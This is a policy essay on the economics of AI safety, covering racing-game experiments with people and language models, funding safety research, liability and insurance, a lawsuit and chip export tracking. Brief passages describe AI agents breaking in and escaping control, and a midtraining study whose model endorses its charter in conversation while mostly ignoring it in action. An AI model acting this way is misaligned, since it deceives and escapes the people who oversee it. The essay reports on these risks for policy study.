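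Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player's actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

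The expected payoffs in points for players who never change their choice are:

| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Always playing Unsafe is therefore a poor choice against a Safe rival when the maximum chance of a setback is 60% or 90%. But a single Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe turns a tie into a win. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, the harshest version of the game, that move brings a 10% chance of a setback and raises the expected payoff from 59 points to about 99, so players still had a strong incentive to cheat a little.

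### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, which were that participants would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60% and that their taste for risk would affect the choice. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Their taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles before the race, did not predict their behaviour. The study was too small to rule out a slight difference between the two groups, but a large one is unlikely.

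The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more than either of the other groups in a simple comparison. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that allow for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. Nationality is a particular concern because 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

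The results did not support the registered predictions, so the researchers looked for other patterns. These findings are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them. The clearest is that participants responded to their opponents. In the fullest regressions, when a participant had just played Safe, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds that the participant would choose Unsafe next by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. Simpler regressions give a factor of 2.3 to 2.4. The type of regression the researchers had registered gives only 1.3, which just misses statistical significance.

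The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each full step a participant was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant, and it is not significant if the regression omits the participant's first move. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again than those who were behind. Participants who opened with Unsafe tended to choose it more often later, though this result is only marginally significant in the fullest regression.

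The regressions also do not prove that one player's move caused the other's. Each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so two players who have provoked each other for several rounds will seem to be responding to the latest move. Researchers could test this more directly by pairing people with a computer rival whose moves were set in advance.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models in August, with each model playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

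Responses to risk differed in ways the averages don't show. The table shows how often five of the models chose Unsafe at each maximum, alongside results for people and for a simulation of developers who imitate successful strategies. The figures for people leave out the first round. The simulated developers can always play Safe, always play Unsafe, or open with either and then copy their rival.

| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
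|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Simulated developers | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The simulated developers switch abruptly because at 90% the best strategy is to open with Safe and then copy the rival. A developer that does this against an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind for the whole race, so it can never suffer a setback. Claude Opus 5 came closest to this switch, choosing Unsafe in nearly every round at low risk and almost never at high risk.

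People's play varied much more than any single model's. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play and found that people used all of them, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three cautious ones. The models also relied on different information. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, but it was almost no help in predicting GPT-5-nano's next move.

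One sentence in the prompt could have a larger effect than all of this. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk rather than avoided it raised its use of Unsafe by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own taste for risk had made no measurable difference. The results of a simulated race between language models may therefore depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the rules of the race.

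Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played the versions with more companies:

| | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unlike the labs in Gan's baseline, neither model became steadily more reckless as rivals joined. But the payoffs for each round also change with the number of players, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition. With no personality in the prompt, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When prompted to act as a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last, probably because a model that often plays Unsafe tends to be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in every position.

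It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on an eighth, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The other seven may have done better, but four of them were small, low-cost versions, so their play is weak evidence about the most capable systems and the companies that build them.

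### From a setback to a fine

Unlike a fine, the setback in the experiment could happen only to a player who won or tied. A player who was behind could choose Unsafe at no risk unless it caught up. This may explain some of the recklessness of trailing players, which Fernández Domingos and Han attribute to a fear of falling behind. A regulator could remove this exemption by fining companies whether or not they win.

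The lack of any difference between 60% and 90% is therefore not evidence that heavier fines would fail. But it suggests a problem with penalties that grow in proportion to the number of violations, since the first violation brings only a small penalty and may be all a company needs to get ahead. Suppose a fine replaced the setback in a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe. One Unsafe move would gain a player about 51 points, so the expected fine would have to exceed 51 points to deter it. If an inspector caught one violation in three, the fine would have to exceed 154 points, about one and a half times the prize.

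Removing an offender's lead could be more practical than fining it. In Han and colleagues' model, losing speed has a large effect, but losing a round's income has none. A regulator could get a similar effect by delaying the offender's next release or restricting its access to compute. Quick enforcement would also matter if people really do copy an opponent's Unsafe moves, because stopping the first violation would prevent some later ones. However, participants saw every move immediately, and real developers often cannot see what their rivals are doing.

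The stakes were also small. The prize was £2, and participants could earn at most £5 on top of a £2 fee. No participant had investors or lawyers involved in the game, or a reputation at risk. A frontier developer has more to lose from a penalty and far more to gain from winning, and the experiment cannot show which would affect its decisions more.

Participants also could not harm bystanders. An Unsafe move could make the rival lose the prize, but a setback ruined only the player who suffered it. Some people might be more careful if their choices could hurt bystanders, while others might be less careful if someone else bore the loss. Sanctions exist largely because of this second group.

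## Paying for safety research as a public good

A government or a charity can pay for safety without falling behind, unlike the competitors in Han and colleagues' simulated race. The usual argument for this funding is that safety is a public good, and markets undersupply public goods. Some parts of AI safety fit the strict definition of a public good, while others are scarce goods that people compete for.

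### Which parts are public goods

A good is public if nobody can keep others from benefiting from it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A stable climate is an example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this framework to AI. A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good, since it protects people in every country whether or not they helped pay for it. Published safety research is also a public good. Research that a company keeps secret meets only the second condition, because the company can keep others from benefiting even though sharing the research would not use it up. Compute, funding and skilled researchers meet neither condition.

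Because safety research is a public good, each company or country can wait for another to pay for it and then use it free. Safety researchers are also scarce, so a new grant may only move one of them from an existing safety team to another. A grant adds to the total amount of research if it brings in people from other fields or pays for compute that researchers would otherwise lack.

Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research. Blomquist and colleagues consider some of it clearly separable, such as incident response plans, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content. Other work, including alignment research and anything that makes a model more reliable, tends to make the model more capable too. When a funder pays for that work and publishes it, everyone gets the capability gains for free as well.

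Public goods differ in how individual contributions combine. One laboratory can discover a technique that the whole world can use, but disease control depends on the country that does least, because an outbreak there spreads to the rest. AI safety has both features. A grant can pay for the discovery of a safety technique, but protection from a dangerous system still depends on the least careful developer.

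Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety a global public good may blur the responsibility of the few companies and states that create most of the danger. It may also discourage private research if companies must share their advances and still bear the expense. In Gan's model, immediate publication made labs do less capability research, and a duty to publish safety findings could reduce safety research for the same reason.

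### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and four companies that build or host frontier models: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

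Projects must address one of two questions set out in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, or how to design systems that do not try. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. One of the partners, the Canadian research institute CIFAR, funds four of the projects at $165,000 each for a year.

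Applicants first submit a short proposal. Shortlisted applicants then spend about four weeks improving it with an expert sponsor, and a panel that excludes the sponsors assesses the result. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice, and a team able to deliver. These don't cover whether a project would also speed up capability research or whether the work would have happened anyway, though each funder may add criteria of its own. UK AISI's *Grants* does include a condition that the work would not have happened anyway, but for the separate Challenge Fund.

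The first of those omissions matters for at least one project. Researchers at Stanford are developing a training method with more predictable outcomes, which could make it easier to steer models away from unsafe behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the model's internal design makes training converge faster and improves performance. If it does, it would help careless developers as well as careful ones. The project may well be worth funding, but the capability gain is a drawback that the published criteria leave out.

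Most projects were due to last between six months and two years, so there are few results yet. One comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which the Alignment Project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving jointly funded. Alignment midtraining means training a model on many documents about how it should behave, before teaching it particular tasks. This is meant to help the model behave well in situations that its later training does not cover.

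The researchers had a model choose crews for fictional trading ships. In midtraining, the model trained on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents describing dispatchers who obeyed a charter of rules even when a cheaper crew was available. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often.

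Baines and colleagues concluded that there is not enough public evidence to be confident that midtraining can solve the core difficulties of aligning powerful AI. Every developer can use this warning for free, and a company that sells models has little reason to pay for a public demonstration that a popular method is fragile. Public experiments like this one are also limited because frontier developers keep much of their training process secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' own versions of the method have the same weakness.

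When the government announced the first grants in February, it said a second round would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### How small the sums are

At February 2026 exchange rates, £27 million was about $36 million. In the financial year that ended in June 2025, a month before the project began, Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres, or about $36 million every four hours.

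Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, put worldwide spending on alignment research at less than $400 million a year, or 0.3% of the venture capital that went to AI start-ups in 2024. He reached this rough ceiling by adding $100 million for government institutes to an estimate of $176 million for charities, companies and universities, then leaving a generous margin for error. He calculated that the worldwide total would rise almost tenfold if 11 countries with existing or planned AI safety institutes each contributed an extra 1% of public research spending.

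Philanthropic funding has grown since then. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a single award more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Resolution is a nonprofit started by researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus. Redwood Research, which investigated the July break-ins by OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant, about as much as the 60 British-led projects receive in total.

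Much of the future funding for safety research depends on the companies whose products the research is meant to make safe. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links this funding to AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If much of that money goes to safety research, the field will have the most funding when frontier developers are doing well, and a rule that slowed those developers could also reduce that funding.

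### Five ways to pay

The Alignment Project mostly pays researchers while they do the work. Funders could instead pay only for results, or make safety work cheaper for anyone who wants to do it.

| | Who bears the risk of failure | How a recipient can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Mostly the funder | Present capability work as safety work |
| Prize | The researcher | Pass the judges' test without solving the problem |
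| Promise to buy | The developer | Lobby for an easy specification and build no more than it requires |
| Subsidised compute | The funder for the compute, the researcher for the time | Use the chips for capability research |
| Tax relief | The company, with a share for the taxpayer | Relabel research it already does |

A grant funder loses its money if the research produces nothing useful. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets terms that limit this loss. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears after a progress report, and it may ask for part of the money back if a team does not finish and has no good reason. A team that finishes and finds its idea does not work keeps the money, as it should, because that finding is useful to others.

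However, the terms do not guarantee that the research will be a public good. Recipients own what they invent, although the project gets a free licence to use it. Funders set limits on publication case by case. Start-ups may receive investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant, and their investors will often profit more from a method that competitors can't copy.

A prize costs the funder little unless somebody succeeds. But researchers have to finance the work themselves, which favours those who already have money. The judges also need a test that only a real solution can pass. In the shipping experiment, a judge who relied on conversation would have given full marks to the model that followed its charter 13% of the time.

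A purchase commitment creates a market for a product that does not exist yet. In 2009, governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment to help buy pneumococcal vaccines that met a set standard for poor countries. A government could similarly promise to buy AI services from any developer whose system passed a demanding safety test. This would reward the developer for using a safe design as well as for discovering one. A clinical trial can show whether a vaccine protects children, but there is no comparable test of how a very capable AI will behave once it has real power. The promised purchases would also have to be large compared with what the developer could earn by selling a less safe system sooner.

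Subsidised compute helps academics who cannot afford large experiments. When the Alignment Project launched, DIGIT reported that the project was offering up to £5 million in cloud credits. Developers offer credits too. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) promises grants of up to $50,000 each, in credits for the company's own training service, for safety research on models that anyone can download. Such credits probably cost the company less than their face value, and they bring researchers to its product.

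Cheaper compute can make competing developers less safe, since the same chips improve both safety and performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their spending between the two. When the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes them safer only if performance scales faster with spending than safety does. Under that condition, a general compute subsidy would increase the danger. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wishes, but the choice of developer matters. Supporting one that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually helps, whereas supporting one that is only slightly more concerned often reduces safety. A government would find it hard to tell these two kinds of developer apart, particularly if developers could get money by appearing cautious.

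Tax relief lets the company choose which research to do. Fox mentions a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to give AI companies tax credits for investing in alignment. The company still pays most of the bill, so it has a reason not to waste the money. But it also makes the first decision about which spending to label as alignment. Suppose a company spends $100 million on safety and $900 million on making its models more reliable. If it can relabel the $900 million as alignment, a 20% credit gives it an extra $180 million for no new research. A developer that makes a loss owes little tax, so the credit will not affect its choices unless the government pays it out in cash.

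Blomquist and colleagues call this kind of relabelling "safety-washing". It is also a risk with grants and compute subsidies, but there funders can at least review a proposal and reject it. The publication rule that the AI Futures Project suggested for safety compute could also apply to research that earns a tax credit.

### Safety that customers pay for

Some safety work has paying customers already, and a subsidy for it may be wasted. Tsoy modelled a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses business and the provider does not. Both can reduce such errors by collecting training data, and the amount that protects an agency is

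effective data = k + n^ρ

where k is the agency's own data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data suits the agency's task. At ρ = 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth only 100 of the agency's, but they help every agency at once.

An agency that makes fewer errors has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Because part of its gain is its rivals' loss, it invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Suppose there are five agencies, their services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the data halves the cost of errors. By Tsoy's formulas, each agency's safety level is then about 50% above the level that maximises industry profit. It is still about 3% below the best level for the agencies, the provider and their customers together, and the calculation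 of that best level does not directly count the harm that errors do to customers.

The provider has a weaker incentive because it profits from safety only through the fees it negotiates with each agency. If it has half the bargaining power, it pays the full cost of its data but collects at most half of the benefit. At ρ = 0.5, it then gathers at most about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies also gather some. The agencies would all gain by paying it to gather more data, but each negotiates separately.

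Tsoy compared three remedies. Audits that enforce a minimum level of safety cost the public only what it takes to administer them, but they reduce profits, and a very strict minimum could lead agencies to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market. Higher fines for accidents also increase investment but reduce profits. Subsidies increase both, but someone has to fund them. Tsoy suggests that a tax on the participants could cover part of the provider's subsidy.

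Whether a subsidy improves safety also depends on which company receives it. While the agencies are still adding data, they cut their own effort to match any improvement the provider makes, so subsidising the provider saves the agencies money but leaves total safety unchanged. Subsidising the agencies does raise total safety. Once the provider does so much that the agencies add nothing, only a subsidy to the provider helps. Auditing the provider also fails to raise total safety if the required minimum is too low, because the agencies again do less.

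The analysis assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risk. It covers errors that become steadily rarer as developers collect more data, and for which the responsible firm loses some business. A disaster that mainly harmed outsiders would not give firms the same reason to invest, so Tsoy's result is not evidence that competition protects the public from such a disaster.

### Developers that ignore the results

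Even excellent research does not slow down a developer that ignores it. In the earlier example of ten developers, a free method that raised each one's chance of building safely from 95% to 98% would cut the chance of a dangerous system from 40% to 18%. But suppose one of the ten is reckless and chooses the safe design only half the time, whatever researchers publish. The same method then lowers the chance from 68% to 58%, and most of the remaining risk comes from that developer.

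The objection is strongest against a developer that cares only about speed. Other developers may skip precautions because precautions are expensive, and research can make them cheaper. In the payoff table at the start, a discovery that cut the safety cost by more than one point would lead a developer to take precautions without a subsidy or fine. Part of the gain may disappear if developers respond by going faster, as Gan's developers did.

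Safety research also produces tests and methods that regulators can require. A government cannot require a test that nobody has invented, and a company can more easily resist a rule when the only known way to follow it is ruinously expensive. Funding the research first could make the rules behind later sanctions cheaper to follow and harder to dispute.

Fox also argues that a major, concerted effort would be useful even if alignment turns out to be impossible, because policymakers would learn from its failure something important about the technology they were allowing companies to build. They could not learn this from the failure of an effort on the scale of the Alignment Project, which might have failed only because it was too small.

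## Liability and insurance for frontier developers

A developer that ignores free safety research may still care what an accident would cost it. The labs in Gan's model gave no weight to harm to the public. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, is a direct way to make real developers take that harm into account. Damages grow with the harm, unlike a fine with a maximum set by law. A court also does not need to know beforehand which precautions are worthwhile, because the company that would pay has a reason to find out.

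The effect of liability depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that courts in practice often judge this by comparing the company with the rest of its industry. A developer may therefore escape liability for skipping a precaution that all its rivals skip. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American developers are subject mainly to state liability law, since Congress has not passed a proposed federal duty of care.

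### A precaution that pays for itself

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $20 billion of harm to outsiders. A precaution costing $80 million a year would halve that chance. It would lower the expected harm by $100 million a year, so it is worth having. But the developer will compare the $80 million with its own expected saving, which varies a great deal:

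| Developer's position | Expected yearly saving |
|---|---|
| Not liable | $0 |
| Liable, with assets of $5 billion | $25 million |
| Liable, and able to pay $20 billion | $100 million |
| Liable and able to pay, but believes the risk is a tenth of its true size | $10 million |
| Fully insured, and the insurer can check the precaution | $100 million |
| Fully insured, and the insurer cannot check it | $0 |

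Suppose a precaution costs $80 million and reduces a developer's expected claims from $200 million to $100 million. If the developer is fully insured and the premium just covers expected claims, taking the precaution lowers the premium by $100 million, which is more than the precaution costs. But if the insurer cannot tell whether the precaution is in place, the premium is the same either way, and the developer has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

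Insurers can limit moral hazard by leaving the customer to pay the first part of any loss, inspecting its operations, or rejecting a claim after gross negligence. They can also refuse cover until the customer adopts a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do when they require a second login step. If the law makes insurance compulsory, a refusal stops the activity. Monitoring can work well. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers track them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer.

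But insurers profit from fewer claims, which doesn't always mean less harm. Some cyber insurers have steered customers towards lawyers who keep damaging findings about a breach out of court. Trout considers this the worst way for insurance to fail as a means of reducing harm, and favours strict liability partly because it leaves less to argue about. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against rare, large spills generally made them more careful.

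### Whether large developers could pay

An insurer can improve on liability only if developers take too little care under liability alone. The textbook reason they might is that they can't pay the full damages they would owe, as with the $5 billion company in the table. Trout had earlier treated this as the main problem in AI and was surprised to conclude that it is not, at least for the largest developers.

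He asked which companies could survive a sudden $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, because they would have had to raise the money from investors who might have been scared off. Those judgements date from mid-2025, and Anthropic has since become far more valuable. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that it could go public at more than $1 trillion. But the company could not spend its valuation directly, and a disaster would probably reduce it just when the company had to pay.

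The finding is also narrow, because a company that can pay $20 billion may be unable to pay $2 trillion. No insurer could pay $2 trillion either, so insurance would not cover the difference.

Trout thinks other distortions matter more:

- Research into rare disasters brings little commercial advantage in the short time a start-up has to prove itself.
- Safety research is a public good, so developers do too little of it.
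- One developer's accident could turn the public against the whole industry, but the careless developer would bear only part of that loss.
- Founders tend to be overconfident, and the one who moves fastest is likely to be the one who most underestimates the danger.

Insurance could help with all four. An insurer that puts the risk at 1% bases the premium on that estimate, whatever the founder believes. If a single insurer covered every frontier developer, its conditions would act as a common rule, and it could pay for research that no developer would fund alone.

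This part of the argument rests on theory and analogy. To show that money is not the main issue, Trout asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. His guess that they would not is plausible but hardly evidence. He also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research. He sees little case for government intervention in the market for everyday AI accidents, which specialist AI insurers now cover.

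### How insurers handled earlier catastrophes

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. Utilities were unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, and in 1957 the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which made insurance compulsory, settled who would be liable and promised government support for losses above the insured amount. Insurers formed a joint pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which sends engineers to inspect reactors and charges more to insure the riskier ones. A 1981 study used the premiums to calculate that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. Later research on actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

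The pool's inspections did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It took that accident to frighten plant operators into setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual covers only plants that belong to the institute, and the institute's inspections now affect their premiums. Trout finds that mutuals generally prevent losses better than insurers owned by outside investors, because the members keep what they save.

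Insurers' results in other fields varied. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims that year came to only 32% of cyber premiums, partly because policies exclude or cap the largest losses. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19, but business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the September 11 attacks, American insurers usually included terrorism cover at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

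Trout concludes that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they have thought of it, even with little data, but do badly with dangers nobody has considered. Many people have considered the danger of losing control of an AI system, but how it would happen is much less clear. An insurer would need some idea of how it would happen to decide which precautions deserve a discount.

### Losses too large to insure

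Insurers normally rely on averages. With 1,000 independent policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, an insurer expects about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. But if all 1,000 customers depend on the same AI model, a single flaw could produce 1,000 claims at once. Insuring the developers instead of their customers does not solve this, since there are too few frontier developers for their good and bad years to average out. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums, and the models change so quickly that last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's.

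The damage could also exceed what insurers can pay. American property and casualty insurers together held about $1.1 trillion in 2023 to absorb unexpected losses of every kind. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

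If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Trout accepts that extinction is uninsurable but expects that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. That seems reasonable where both have the same cause, such as weak security that lets an AI agent escape. It is less convincing for a system that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop, because there might be no smaller accident first.

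### What insurers offered and excluded

In 2025, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. Brokers expected existing cover for professional errors, injuries and cyberattacks to pay for most of the harm seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright infringement. Some insurers had begun to exclude AI, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI.

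Other insurers, including start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo and the established companies Chubb and Munich Re, saw a new market and offered AI policies. These covered small and medium-sized failures of AI products. Existing policies offered little cover for catastrophes, because they almost always excluded warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and limited the payment for any one claim.

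Insurance can fall short even for losses far smaller than a catastrophe. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

### Compulsory cover, state backing and punitive damages

Trout would require a few frontier developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against named catastrophes. They could not buy it from a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would not assess the risk independently. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects that cover of a few hundred million dollars would cost 6% to 10% of the insured amount each year, and that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. He therefore argues that governments should encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make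 insurers create a joint pool if the developers do not.

At a premium of 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which a leading developer could afford. But $2 billion is a small part of the possible harm, so the premium would reflect only a small part of the danger. Most of the incentive for safety would have to come from the conditions attached to the policy. A mutual insurer would draw its expertise from the developers it was meant to discipline, and they might prefer lenient conditions. Under a negligence rule, even an independent insurer with a monopoly might resist higher safety standards, since these would make more of its customers liable.

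A government could cover losses beyond the private limit and charge developers for the protection. If the charge reflected each developer's risk, it would work like a tax on that risk and would not depend on anyone surviving to collect compensation. However, officials would have to set it without loss data and under pressure from an industry that many governments want to support. A charge that is too low subsidises risk. A flat charge, such as the fixed amount per barrel that funds the American oil spill fund, does not reward care.

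The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for near misses, so that a developer pays for the catastrophe it risked as well as the harm it did. Suppose a careless practice has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 1-in-10 chance of a near miss that does $10 million of damage. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 billion. For the developer's expected liability to cover that harm, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for the near miss.

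These punitive damages would be 1,000 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach even ten times. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Developers would also gain more by hiding their near misses as awards grew larger.

### The suit to halt frontier development

Courts award damages after harm has occurred, but they can issue an injunction, an order to stop an activity, beforehand. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court for an injunction to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

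The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two are developing AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning that it harms the public's health or comfort.

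*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), whose first plaintiff is Irreplaceable Education Fund, relies heavily on the companies' own statements, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning about insurance. It also alleges that OpenAI did not discover the July break-ins until days later. If true, this shows how hard it would be for an insurer or a court to learn of a near miss in time.

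Because the plaintiffs want an injunction rather than money, the companies' ability to pay does not matter. An injunction would bind five competitors at once, much as a common rule does, but not their rivals abroad. One obstacle is that the law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court has allowed a nonprofit to count staff time spent opposing a practice as such a loss, so the plaintiffs may be able to meet this requirement. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

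States have brought narrower cases against OpenAI alone. Florida sued in June and in September asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, a request still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states sued in October, seeking financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that these are aligned with human values. OpenAI replied to Florida that policy should apply to the entire industry, which suits OpenAI but is also the usual argument for a common rule.

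Developers that slow down together may also face antitrust suits. In September, one suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A mutual that set safety conditions for all its members could face a similar accusation, which is one reason Trout wants the government to require the insurance rather than let developers arrange it themselves.

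## Tracking where AI chips are: the Chip Security Act

Insurers, courts and regulators can act only on what they know about a developer. Chips are the easiest of a developer's inputs to track because each chip is in one place at a time and an inspector can count it, whereas data and research ideas are easily copied. Very few firms make AI chips. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

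The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. It is meant to keep them out of China and does not limit what American developers build at home. It could still affect their choices, because American labs have little room to slow down when a foreign rival is close behind. If a shortage of chips held that rival back, the labs would have more room, though they might not use it. Enforcing any treaty that limited chips would also require knowing where they are.

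### Chips that reach China

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who had just published a study of chip tracking with two colleagues.

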